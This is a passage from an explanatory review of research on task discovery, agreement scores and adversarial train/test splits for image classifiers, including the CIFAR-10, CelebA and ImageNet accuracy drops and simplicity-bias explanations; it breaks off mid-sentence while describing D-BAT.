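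The tasks found also depend on the architecture. Atanov and colleagues repeated the search with the MLP and the vision transformer, and scored every task on all three kinds of network. Tasks found with ResNet-18 did not necessarily score well on the transformer. The scores of ResNet-18 and the MLP had a correlation of 0.8 on human-labelled tasks alone, but only 0.17 when the tasks found with ResNet-18 were included. Comparisons that use only human-labelled tasks can make two architectures look more alike in what they generalise on than they are, because those tasks are a small and unrepresentative sample of what a network can learn.

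On the unrelated datasets where scores for human-labelled tasks varied widely, scores for the discovered tasks stayed almost the same for ResNet-18 and the MLP. Colour is a usable cue in nearly any picture, but a rule for separating animals from vehicles doesn't apply to a computer-generated scene of cubes and spheres.

On TinyImageNet, where the human-labelled tasks had scored below 0.65, all the discovered tasks scored above 0.8.

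### Steering the search towards objects

The search found few of the human-labelled tasks. To check this, Atanov and colleagues looked for the division of the encoder's space that came closest to each human-labelled task. The match was poor for most tasks, although it improved as d increased. The search is designed to find a varied set of high-agreement tasks and does not favour those that are meaningful to people, which are a small part of what is available.

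The search can be steered towards labellings that depend less on colour. SimCLR trains a network without labels by teaching it to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. One alteration is a random change of colour, so the network's outputs come to depend less on colour. Atanov and colleagues repeated the search using the outputs of a SimCLR-trained ResNet-50, instead of raw images, as the input to a small encoder. They still trained the two inner networks on raw pixels, so the change affected which labellings the search considered but not what the agreement score measured.

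The new tasks were more about objects. One grouped vehicles despite their different backgrounds. The best matches to the human-labelled tasks were also noticeably closer. The tasks the search finds this way depend on the alterations used in the earlier training. If those had included rotation, for instance, the search would tend to miss tasks that depend on which way up an object is.

Later work extends this search to recover human labels without being given any. *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (2023) describes HUME, a method that uses features from pretrained networks to search for the labelling on which linear classifiers generalise best. On STL-10, which has ten object classes, the labellings with the lowest error matched the human ones almost perfectly. The link was weaker on a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, where the correlation between a labelling's error and its distance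 from the human labels was 0.47. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) extends HUME to foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. All these searches select labellings that generalise well, and the features they start from largely determine whether those labellings resemble "blue or orange" or "cat or truck".

### Tasks from untrained networks

Task discovery took about 24 hours even on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, and Atanov and colleagues name the computing time as an obstacle to using it on large datasets. The search finds some high-agreement tasks but is not guaranteed to find them all, and there may be no encoder whose cuts produce every such task and nothing else.

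Atanov and colleagues also found a way to produce high-agreement labels with much less computation. They use the outputs of an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Such a network usually puts all the images in the same class, which scores well only trivially, as labelling everything 0 does. They therefore rank the images by the network's raw output and split the ranking in the middle, giving one label to the top half and the other to the bottom half. The resulting *random-network task* scores about 0.85, level with the human-labelled and discovered tasks, and requires no optimisation.

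Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, trace the lopsided answers to the network's design. They passed CIFAR-10's images of dogs and cats through untrained two-layer convolutional networks. With ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region), most networks gave nearly every image the same label. With tanh units (which squash values smoothly into the range from −1 to 1) and average pooling, the networks usually split the images evenly between the two labels.

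With random weights, the output for each class has its own average level and varies around it from image to image. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) compares these two kinds of variation. If the levels differ a lot and the outputs vary only a little between images, the same class wins for almost every image. For example, if the first output is always between 5 and 6 and the second is always between 1 and 2, every image gets the first label, even though the outputs still differ between images. Ranking the images keeps those differences, and splitting the ranking at the median removes the effect of the levels.

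However, random networks tend to produce similar tasks. The average similarity between 32 of these tasks was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the discovered tasks. Atanov and colleagues tried to build a varied set: they drew networks one at a time and kept a task only if its similarity to every task already kept was below 0.55. They had to draw more and more networks to find each new task, and the tasks they kept had slightly lower agreement scores. The lack of variety matters little if only one task is needed to split a dataset. The result also depends on how the networks' starting weights are drawn. Atanov and colleagues used the standard scheme in the PyTorch software library, and they warn that other weights may not give a high-agreement task.

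### Why random weights give learnable labels

Although networks can only memorise random labels, they can consistently learn the output of a network with random weights, because that output is still a function of the pixels, and usually a simple one.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied the functions that small networks compute when their weights are random. They fed each network every point of a two-dimensional grid and drew the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives broad, smooth areas of light and dark, while a complex one looks like television static. They measured complexity by how much fine detail the picture has (its frequencies), by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compresses. For networks with ReLU units, nearly every draw of the weights gave a simple function, whatever the depth of the network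 or the size of the weights.

With tanh or sine units, the random functions became much more complex as the weights or depth increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity, while the number of units per layer had no effect. ResNet-18 has both ReLU units and residual connections, so by this account its random functions should be simple. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. Its random functions looked like static, and although it could be trained, it was useless in practice.

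A simple function gives similar images similar outputs. If an untrained network ranks one picture of open sea near the top, it probably ranks most other pictures of open sea there too. A second network can learn this pattern from the training images, but there would be no such pattern if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

That explains why the labels are learnable, but two trained networks must also extend them in the same way. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose input is seven bits, which gives 128 possible inputs and makes a function a list of 128 zeros and ones. If K is the length of the list's shortest description, the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked at random is almost always complicated. Random weights, however, produce any particular function with a probability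 that falls roughly as 2^−K, so a function whose description is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. The two effects cancel, and simple functions come up about as often as complex ones even though there are far fewer of them.

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly. A learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half, while a network with the usual bias towards simple functions did well on simple targets. The researchers weakened this bias by using tanh units and larger starting weights. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than average, but there were so many complex functions that the networks made many more errors on simple targets. Fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST,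 a set of handwritten digits, also generalised worse when the researchers weakened the bias in this way.

The strength of a learner's bias affects agreement because a weakly biased learner can easily learn a different function each time it is trained. With a strong bias, a few simple functions take up most of the probability, so two runs tend to learn nearly the same one. This explanation is an inference, since none of these experiments measured the agreement score of a random-network task, but it fits both the high scores and the resemblance between tasks from different random networks.

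It also assumes that training keeps the preferences a network starts with. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested how well networks with random weights can perform without gradient training. For small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, they estimated the typical test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images perfectly. With 30 MNIST images, the typical setting of their basic network scored 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also generally narrowed with more data in the other networks they tried and on a second dataset. Training clearly improves accuracy, especially with few examples, but the architecture accounts for a growing share of the result as the amount of data increases. Six hundred images is still a very small training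 set compared with CIFAR-10's.

Agreement scores may be high only because neither trained network has moved far from its start. Untrained networks resemble one another, so a new network already partly matches a random-network task. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, give some reason to doubt this explanation. They trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With plain SGD and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting size, although every network fitted its training images. With Adam, which Atanov and colleagues used to measure agreement, the range was only 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of SGD it disappeared. Teney and colleagues started a simplicity-biased network from weights that computed a complex function, and training did not lead to a complex solution.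 They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained and the trained function, rather than the untrained function shaping the trained one.

A preference for simple functions doesn't always help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design replacements for ReLUs, choosing whichever generalised best on a given dataset. On tabular data, the best units gave more complex functions and clearly higher accuracy. New units also helped when a network had to predict an image's class as a number on a scale instead of choosing from a list. For ordinary image classification, the gains were tiny, and a search that started from ReLUs produced a unit very close to GELU, a widely used smoothed ReLU. The bias that makes a random network's labels easy to learn is therefore close to the best one available for learning human labels on the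 same images.

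## How an adversarial split is built, and the accuracy drops it causes

An adversarial split needs two labellings of the same images. One is the target task, such as blond or not blond. The other is the *splitting task*, a labelling that networks learn easily but that has little to do with the target. The discovered tasks and random-network tasks described above both qualify. The splitting task's labels only determine which images go to training and which to test, and no network is trained to predict them here.

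Write τ(x) for the target label of image x and s(x) for its splitting label. The rule that Atanov and colleagues use is

X_tr = { x in X : τ(x) = s(x) }

X_te = { x in X : τ(x) ≠ s(x) }

Images whose two labels match go to training, and the rest go to test.

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs, 500 of vehicles (label 1) and 500 of animals (label 0). The splitting task gives label 1 to every picture with a blue background and label 0 to the others. If the background has nothing to do with the object, there are 250 photographs of each combination:

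| | Blue background (s = 1) | Other background (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (τ = 1) | 250, to training | 250, to test |
| Animal (τ = 0) | 250, to test | 250, to training |

The training set has ships at sea, airplanes in the sky, deer in forests and frogs on mud. The test set has trucks on roads and birds in the sky. Each set has 500 pictures, half of them animals, and every label is correct.

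The rules "vehicles are 1" and "blue backgrounds are 1" both fit the training set perfectly. On the test set, the vehicle rule is always right and the background rule is always wrong.

In the full set of 1,000 images, the background doesn't help predict the object. The split turns it into a spurious cue, because the background now predicts the object correctly for every training image and wrongly for every test image.

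The rule needs only a list of zeros and ones. The person applying it doesn't need to know what pattern in the images those numbers reflect, or to first train a network on the target task and collect its mistakes.

If we swap the names 0 and 1 in the splitting task, so that blue backgrounds get 0, the training set becomes the test set and vice versa. Each splitting task therefore gives two splits of the same data.

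### Accuracy as a measure of what the network followed

With two classes, accuracy on such a split has an exact interpretation. On every test image, the target label and the splitting label are different. There are only two labels, so the network's answer must match exactly one of them:

[f(x; w) = τ(x)] + [f(x; w) = s(x)] = 1

Averaging over the test images gives

accuracy = 1 − F

where F is the share of test images on which the network's answer is the splitting label. I.e., test accuracy is one minus the share of test images on which the network follows the splitting task. This holds for every network, however it was trained.

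Accuracy of 50% means the network followed the two tasks equally often, and accuracy of zero means it learned the splitting task perfectly. Accuracy of 20%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, means the network gave the splitting label on 80% of the images.

The two tasks have identical labels on the training set, so training on one is the same as training on the other. If we scored the same network on predicting blue backgrounds, its accuracy would be 1 minus its accuracy on vehicles. Atanov and colleagues point out this symmetry when they plot results for pairs of tasks, since either task in a pair can be the target.

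A low score also tells us something about agreement. The agreement score is at least 2 · ACC(h) − 1 for any labelling h of the test images, and we are free to choose the splitting labels as h. The networks match those with accuracy F, so

AS ≥ 2F − 1 = 1 − 2 · accuracy

If networks average 20% accuracy on the target task, two of them must give the same wrong answer on at least 60% of the test images.

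"Follows" describes only the network's answers. We can't tell from accuracy whether a network matches the "blue background" labels by looking at the background or at something that tends to go with it, such as the picture's overall brightness.

### A coin-toss splitting task gives a random split

Suppose that we toss a fair coin for each image and use the results as the splitting task. A vehicle goes to training if its coin gives 1, which has probability one half. An animal goes to training if its coin gives 0, which also has probability one half. Every image therefore has the same 50% chance of landing in the training set, whatever it shows and wherever the other images go. That is exactly a random split. (The sizes vary a little, because nobody has fixed them in advance. With 50,000 images, the training set will have 25,000 give or take about 110.)

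The accuracy identity still holds, so a network that gets 94% on a random split agrees with the coin tosses on the other 6% of test images. The coin tosses match the target labels on every training image, just as the blue backgrounds did, but they contain no pattern that extends to new images, so the network doesn't learn them instead of the target task.

Conversely, every split has exactly one splitting task. For any division of the images into training and test sets, this task is the labelling s(x) that equals τ(x) on the training images and the opposite label on the test images. Applying the rule to s gives back the same division, so choosing a split is the same as choosing a labelling. Nearly all labellings have agreement scores close to chance, so nearly all splits are harmless.

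Could a random split turn out adversarial by bad luck? Imagine 50,000 images and a cue that is present in half of them and unrelated to the label, so that cue and label match on 25,000. Now draw 25,000 training images at random. On average, cue and label match in 50% of them. The standard deviation of that percentage is

√( (0.5 × 0.5 / 25,000) × (25,000 / 49,999) ) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 percentage points. The second factor is there because we draw without putting images back, which makes the result vary less. About 95% of random splits will have a match rate between 49.6% and 50.4%. The adversarial split needs 100%, which is more than 220 standard deviations away. Only one choice of 25,000 images would do it, and the number of possible choices has about 15,000 digits.

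Considering many cues at once doesn't help much. Among a million unrelated cues, the best one would match the label by chance in roughly 51% of the training images. Such a cue is almost useless to a network that can find a rule that is right every time.

A cue that correlates with the label across the whole dataset, as snow does with polar bears, predicts the label about equally well in both halves of a random split. The adversarial rule is needed to make the cue go with different labels in the two halves.

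### Keeping the two parts comparable

A drop in accuracy would be uninteresting if the adversarial training set were tiny or had almost no examples of one class. Whether the training set has these flaws depends on the splitting task.

The training set consists of the images on which the two tasks match, so the larger part's share of the data equals the similarity of the two tasks, as defined for task discovery. At the minimum similarity of 0.5, the two parts are equal in size, and at 0.7 the split is 70 to 30.

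The discovered tasks only weakly resemble most human-labelled ones, which is useful because it makes the parts roughly equal in size. Atanov and colleagues attribute this to the similarity penalty in their search. The penalty applies between discovered tasks, not between a discovered task and the target, so it makes equal parts likely for a given target but doesn't guarantee them.

For the two parts to have the same mix of classes and the same size, the splitting task has to cut *each class* in half. Let a be the share of class-1 images with splitting label 1, and b the share of class-0 images with splitting label 0. The training set then receives a share a of class 1 and a share b of class 0. The mix of classes is preserved if a = b, and the two parts are also equal in size if both shares are one half.

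It isn't enough for the splitting task to cut the whole dataset in half. Take 1,000 portraits of which 150 show blond people, and a splitting task that gives each label to 500 portraits:

- If it cuts both groups in half, each part gets 75 blond people and 425 others.
- If all 150 blond people have splitting label 1, the training set gets all of them plus the 500 others with label 0. The test set gets the remaining 350 portraits, and nobody in it is blond.

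A random-network task risks this kind of imbalance because its labels are balanced only over the whole dataset. An untrained network's output could easily depend on how light the picture is, and since blond hair is light, pictures of blond people could get one label more often than the other.

Real splits fall somewhat short of the ideal. In a CIFAR-10 example that Atanov and colleagues illustrate, the four combinations of labels contain 23%, 27%, 23% and 27% of the images, and the training and test sets each get half. The target task separates five classes from the other five, so its labels are balanced overall. These figures imply that the splitting task gives one of its labels to 54% of the images, and that the two target labels cover 46% and 54% of the training set but 54% and 46% of the test set. A network that always gave the more common training label would score 46% on the test set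 instead of 50%, a difference too small to explain a drop of dozens of points.

Atanov and colleagues gave the random splits used for comparison roughly the same sizes and class balance as the adversarial ones, so a network has about as many training examples with either kind of split.

### More than two classes

The rule needs changing for CIFAR-10's ten classes or ImageNet's thousand, because it would leave too few images for training. If the splitting task had ten labels unrelated to CIFAR-10's classes, the two labellings would match on only about a tenth of the images, so sending the matching images to training would leave 5,000 of the 50,000. With a thousand labels, the rule would leave about 1,300 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or roughly one per class.

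Atanov and colleagues instead keep a splitting task with two labels and divide the classes into two groups, C₁ and C₂. The rule becomes

X_tr = { x in X : [τ(x) in C₁] = s(x) }

X_te = { x in X : [τ(x) in C₂] = s(x) }

where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Every class belongs to exactly one group, so each image satisfies exactly one of the two conditions, and no image is left over.

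For example, suppose C₁ is airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, C₂ is dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and the splitting task labels yellowish pictures 1 and bluish ones 0. The training set then contains the yellowish pictures from C₁ and the bluish ones from C₂, and the test set contains the rest, such as bluish airplanes and yellowish ships. The project page of Atanov and colleagues shows a CIFAR-10 split with yellowish pictures in the first five classes and bluish ones in the last five.

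Colour alone no longer determines the class, because it only narrows ten classes down to five. A network still has to learn what distinguishes a cat from a deer. The paper suggests that the network can first use the splitting task to tell the groups apart and then choose a class within the group. If it does, it will assign an airplane against a blue sky to the second group, where it might choose "ship".

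The accuracy identity becomes weaker for the same reason. Let F now be the share of test images on which the network's answer lies in the group that the splitting task points to. On a test image this is always the wrong group, so all of these answers are wrong. But the network can also choose the right group and then the wrong class within it, for instance by calling a cat a deer. If W is the share of test images where this happens, then

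accuracy = 1 − F − W ≤ 1 − F

With two classes, each group contains only one class, so W is zero and the bound is exact again. With more classes, accuracy gives only an upper limit on how often the network followed the splitting task. An accuracy of 41% means that F is at most 59%, but F could in principle be far lower if most of the errors were confusions within a group.

A network that always followed the splitting task would score 0% on a ten-class test, below the 10% it would get by guessing.

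### The measured drops

For CIFAR-10, Atanov and colleagues used tasks found by their search as splitting tasks. They did not run the search on CelebA or ImageNet, and instead used random-network tasks, which require no optimisation. Making such a split takes one pass of the images through an untrained network, not counting the training of the networks under test.

They used a ResNet-18 for CelebA and a ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, for ImageNet. On these two datasets they trained without augmentation. Augmentation is the common practice of randomly cropping, mirroring or otherwise altering the training images to make the network less sensitive to such changes. Both kinds of split divided the data equally, so each network was trained on only half of the original training set.

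The table gives average test accuracy. The ten-way, CelebA and ImageNet figures come from the main results of Atanov and colleagues, and the two-way CIFAR-10 figures come from their project page.

| Target task | Splitting task | Random split | Adversarial split | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | Discovered | 81% ± 3 | 17% ± 4 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | Discovered | 78% ± 4 | 41% ± 10 | 37 |
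| CelebA, blond or not | Random-network | 94% ± 0 | 42% ± 2 | 52 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes, top-1 | Random-network | 59% ± 1 | 29% ± 0 | 30 |

(The project page has the adversarial figures for CelebA and ImageNet the other way round. Its columns are in a different order from the paper's, and it looks as if someone moved the headings and the random-split figures but forgot the adversarial ones.)

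The largest drop is on the two-way version of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 81% on random splits and 17% on adversarial splits with the same kind of network. This experiment covered four human-labelled tasks and 24 pairs of target and splitting task. By the identity, the networks trained on adversarial splits gave the splitting label on the other 83% of the test images, so they extended the splitting task to new images about as reliably as they normally extend a human labelling. By the agreement inequality, any two of these networks must, on average, give the same answer on at least 66% of the test images.

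The drop is smaller with ten classes, as expected when the splitting task can only choose between groups. The 41% accuracy is still well above the 10% from guessing, so the networks did learn a good deal about the classes. The random-split accuracy of 78% is lower than usual because the training set was halved, and it would be around 90% with all of CIFAR-10's training images. The smaller training set affects both columns, so it doesn't contribute to the 37-point drop.

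How often did the ten-way networks follow the splitting task? The published accuracies don't settle this, but one assumption gives a rough idea. Let c be the accuracy of a network on the images where it has picked the right group, so that

accuracy = (1 − F) × c

On the random split, c must be at least 78%, because overall accuracy can't be higher than c. If c stays the same on the adversarial split, F is between 47% and 59%. The same calculation for ImageNet gives between 51% and 71%. These are probably overestimates, because a network that has only seen airplanes in yellowish pictures may well be worse at telling a bluish airplane from a bluish bird. In that case c would be lower on the adversarial split, and F would account for fewer of the errors.

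ImageNet's drop is the smallest in points, but it cuts accuracy in half. This is surprising because the split divided images from a thousand classes using only a single two-label ranking from an untrained network. The networks keep some ability to recognise the classes, since guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The starting accuracy is only 59% because the networks were trained on half the data and without augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way does much better, but this experiment can't show whether its drop would be as large.

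The drops are far too big to be sampling error. Half of ImageNet's training set is about 640,000 images, and an accuracy measured on that many images has a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

The ± figures are standard deviations that include variation from repeated training runs, different random splits, and (for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) different ways of dividing the classes into groups. The spread of 10 points for ten-way CIFAR-10 is large, so some of those adversarial splits were much harder than others, although a split with accuracy one standard deviation above the average would still be 27 points below the random-split score. For CelebA and ImageNet, the paper doesn't list different untrained networks among the sources of variation. Their small spreads of 2 points and less than half a point therefore show that the result is stable for a given splitting task, but don't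 measure how much it would change with a fresh set of random weights. The finding that random networks tend to produce similar tasks makes a big change less likely, but it comes from CIFAR-10.

No dataset in the table appears with both kinds of splitting task, so we can't tell whether the optimised tasks make harder splits than the random-network ones. CelebA has a bigger drop than ten-way CIFAR-10, but it also has only two classes, which makes it easier to attack.

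### Blond hair at 42%

The CelebA result is the only two-class result that uses a random-network task, so the identity applies to it directly. An accuracy of 42% means that the networks' predictions matched the splitting task's labels on 58% of the test images.

This is much weaker than the 83% on two-way CIFAR-10, and there are at least two possible explanations. A network could use the splitting task's cue for 58% of the images and hair for the other 42%, or it could use the cue for 16% and guess at random on the remaining 84%, since 16 plus half of 84 is 58. The agreement inequality doesn't rule out either explanation, because it only requires agreement on 16% of the images. On a balanced test set, we could reasonably call a score of 42% a bit worse than guessing.

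Only 14.8% of CelebA's photographs (29,983 of 202,599) have the blond-hair label, according to Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue of image datasets. If both halves of the split keep this share, a classifier that always answers "not blond" will score about 85%. The random-split accuracy of 94% would then be only 9 points above that baseline, and the adversarial-split accuracy would be 43 points below it.

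The paper says that the random and adversarial splits have the same class balance, but it doesn't give the share of blond people in either. It also says that both kinds of split partition the original dataset, which suggests that no photographs were left out to even up the classes. The splits therefore probably keep the dataset's natural share of blond people. If the classes had been evened up, always giving the same answer would score 50%, and 42% would be much less remarkable.

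With the natural share, the coin-tossing explanation looks doubtful. A network trained on a set where 85% of the people aren't blond should lean towards "not blond" when it is unsure, and that answer would usually be correct. To get only 42%, it has to make a very large number of mistakes in the other direction. Let p be its accuracy on blond people and q its accuracy on everyone else:

0.15p + 0.85q = 0.42

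q is 32% if the network recognises every blond person (p = 1) and 49% if it recognises none (p = 0). The network must therefore mislabel at least half of the non-blond people as blond, and perhaps two-thirds, even though only about one person in seven in the training set was blond.

This can happen because, under the rule, every blond person in the training half has splitting label 1 and everyone else has label 0. In the test half the labels are reversed, so the people who aren't blond, 85% of the total, have the splitting label that went with blond hair in training. A network that relies on this cue will therefore tend to classify them as blond.

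The networks did this even though they could probably have got many answers right by recognising faces from training. The rule splits photographs rather than people, so many of the same people should appear in both halves.

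## Why networks follow the splitting task, and what changes their choice

The target task and the splitting task have identical labels on the training images of an adversarial split, so the data favours neither. If networks learned one or the other at random, they would average 50% accuracy on the test images. The networks trained on two-way CIFAR-10 averaged 17%, so something in the learning algorithm must favour the splitting task.

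Atanov and colleagues hypothesize that when two tasks coincide on the training images, the network learns the one with the higher agreement score.

### All pairs of fourteen tasks

To test this, they took ten discovered tasks and four human-labelled ones on CIFAR-10. For each pair of tasks, τ₁ and τ₂, they made the adversarial split, trained a network, and measured how often its test answers matched τ₁. They plotted this accuracy against AS(τ₁) − AS(τ₂), with both scores taken from random splits, where the two tasks don't compete.

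Accuracy rose with the difference in scores. When either τ₁ or τ₂ had a clearly higher score, networks mostly gave that task's labels. When the scores were close, accuracy was near 50%.

Part of this pattern is guaranteed by symmetry. Swapping the two tasks reverses the sign of the score difference and, by the accuracy identity, turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a. Every point therefore has a partner on the opposite side of the centre, and a straight line fitted to all the points has to pass through 50% at a difference of zero. The upward slope of that line is an empirical finding. The line would be flat if agreement scores were unrelated to the network's choice, and it could have sloped downwards.

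The fourteen tasks make 91 pairs, but these provide less evidence than 91 independent points would, because each task's score is used in 13 pairs and one unusual task can move many points. Six of the pairs also test something slightly different because both tasks are human-labelled. Human labels here depend only on the class, so in these pairs each class goes entirely to training or entirely to test. For instance, if the two tasks give frogs different labels, the network sees no frogs during training.

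### When the scores are close

An accuracy of 50% on both tasks could come about in at least three ways:

- Each run follows one task throughout, and half the runs pick each task. The tasks have opposite labels on every test image, so two runs that pick differently disagree everywhere. The average agreement is 0.5.
- The runs learn nothing that extends to new images and guess. Agreement is again 0.5.
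- All the runs settle on the same labelling, which matches τ₁ on half the test images and τ₂ on the other half. Agreement is close to 1.

Atanov and colleagues measured agreement on the adversarial splits themselves, and it stayed high in most of these cases. This suggests the third explanation, that the networks had learned a rule that was neither τ₁ nor τ₂.

Nobody knows what these third rules are. One might blend the two tasks, such as by classifying by the background when its colour is vivid and by the object when it isn't. It might instead use a cue that has little to do with either task. Either kind of rule would give high agreement and 50% accuracy.

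A splitting task can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when networks don't follow it most of the time. Networks got 81% accuracy on random two-way splits of CIFAR-10, so 50% is still a drop of about 31 points.

### What the hypothesis leaves open

The evidence is a correlation on one dataset, and Atanov and colleagues write that "theoretical analysis is needed" to understand the cause. Agreement scores come from training on one task at a time, so their definition doesn't imply which of two tasks a network will learn when both fit the data. Plausibly, a learning algorithm that strongly favors one rule will find it in separate runs, and also when another rule fits equally well. But some other property of a task, such as how quickly networks learn it, could both raise its agreement score and make networks more likely to choose it. The experiment didn't vary agreement scores independently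 of such properties.

The hypothesis is also hard to apply to tasks with unequal classes, because their chance level of agreement is higher. Chance agreement is about 75% for blond hair on CelebA, compared with 50% for a random-network task. The hypothesis doesn't correct for this difference, so comparing the two tasks' raw scores would be misleading. The CIFAR-10 test mostly avoids the problem because its tasks are roughly balanced.

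### Simplicity bias

A better-known explanation is *simplicity bias*, the preference for simple functions described earlier, which can make a network use simple features of the data and ignore complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise enough to test by measuring a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, if a feature is a single number that is always positive for one class and always negative for the other, one cut at zero separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts.

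When networks were trained on artificial data in which one simple feature and many five-band features each predicted the label perfectly, they used only the simple one. Scrambling all the five-band features, even when there were 249, made no difference to the predictions, while scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple one was removed.

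Shah and colleagues then joined handwritten digits from MNIST to CIFAR-10 photographs, so that every automobile was paired with a zero and every truck with a one. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their predictions, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reaches 95.4% when it must rely on the photographs.

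These joined pictures work like an adversarial split made by hand, with "zero or one" as the splitting task and "automobile or truck" as the target. A network that used only the digit would score close to 0% on test pictures with the pairing reversed.

Both explanations predict this result. The digit task is simpler, and its agreement score must be close to 1, because networks hardly ever confuse zeros with ones. Telling the explanations apart would require setting a simple task against a more complex one with a higher agreement score.

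Shah and colleagues prove that simplicity bias occurs in a small network with one hidden layer and d inputs. The first input is a simple feature, the second is a three-band feature, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the simple input are larger than those on the three-band input by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The three-band weights have hardly moved from their random starting values.

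The network learns the simple feature first, roughly because the three-band feature gives it conflicting signals early on. In the three-band feature, one class has the value 0 and the other has either −1 or 1. At the start of training, a weight change that helps on examples with the value 1 does about as much harm on those with −1, so the weight barely changes. The simple feature has no such cancellation, so the network uses it to bring the error close to zero before learning to use the bands.

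Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it's the worse predictor. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple one and got about 95% on the test data, and trying many training settings didn't improve this. The agreement-score hypothesis doesn't cover this case, because the two rules no longer agree on every training example.

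### Which features count as simple?

Counting straight pieces works for bands on a line but is hard to apply to a feature like "blue background". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several other definitions from the literature. Some researchers call a feature simple if it varies slowly across the space of inputs, or if it depends on only a few directions in that space. Others, following Hermann and Lampinen, call it simple if a linear classifier can predict it from the untrained network's internal values.

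Hermann and Lampinen's definition would explain why random-network tasks make good splitting tasks. The labels in these tasks come from an untrained network's output, so a linear classifier could recover them from that network. Different untrained networks also tend to produce similar tasks.

*Sometimes less is more* also uses the term *availability* for how easily a model can extract and use a feature. Under this definition, the claim that networks use the most available feature is close to a tautology unless someone measures availability separately. Agreement scores have an advantage because researchers can measure them for each task alone and then make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

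Other studies examine the order in which networks learn features. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks usually learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of their internal representations. The order also depends on how common a feature is in the data. Training on the harder feature beforehand narrows the gap in representation but doesn't close it, so learning order is only part of the explanation. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues that early learning can also make a network effectively forget features, including ones it had by chance at initialization, if simpler features are enough to classify the training set perfectly.

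*Position* questions whether simplicity itself matters. Networks do learn the average image of each class first, then how pixel values vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. But the underlying bias could be towards patterns that are very common in the training data, which in natural images may just happen to be simple.

### Would more training data help?

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. In their theory, a network picks the rule with the lowest total cost

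L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training images, and D is the average number of extra bits per image caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per image, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The colour rule is cheaper up to 10,000 images, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

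They tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a pictured digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue, and a watermark at the edge was a complicated cue that predicted the training labels very well. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted. More data made networks rely less on colour, but it could also lead them to memorise the watermarks, which don't predict the label in other data.

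An adversarial split is a special case of this theory. Both tasks fit the training labels perfectly, so D is zero for both and N drops out. The network therefore learns the shorter rule however many images there are, unless the two tasks disagree on some of the new images. This would explain why ImageNet accuracy fell so far even with about 640,000 training images.

Changing the training method can help, at least in simple settings. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the joined digits and photographs and trained networks in successive rounds with a constrained form of gradient descent. The middle layers of networks from the later rounds held much more information about the photographs than the middle layers of networks from the early rounds. However, the method did no better than a set of ordinary networks in another image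 test, which measured how useful the learned features were on a different kind of data.

### The choice depends on the architecture

In the compression theory, L depends on the learning algorithm, because a rule that is short for one architecture may be long for another. Agreement scores also differ between architectures. The correlation between ResNet-18's scores and the MLP's fell from 0.8 to 0.17 when the tasks discovered with ResNet-18 were included. The MLP and the vision transformer resemble each other more than either resembles ResNet-18.

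A split is therefore adversarial for a particular learning algorithm. If a splitting task has a higher score than the target task on ResNet-18 but a lower one on the transformer, the hypothesis predicts that the split will reduce the ResNet's test accuracy but have little effect on the transformer's.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used this difference to study *diversification*, which means training several models that all fit the training labels but give different answers on a separate set of unlabelled images. Ideally, if one model has learned the background, another will have to learn the object. Someone with a few labelled test images can then pick the best model.

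D-BAT, one of the two methods in the study, trains the first model normally and then adds a second. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the models give to label 1 on an unlabelled image. The second model's training adds the penalty

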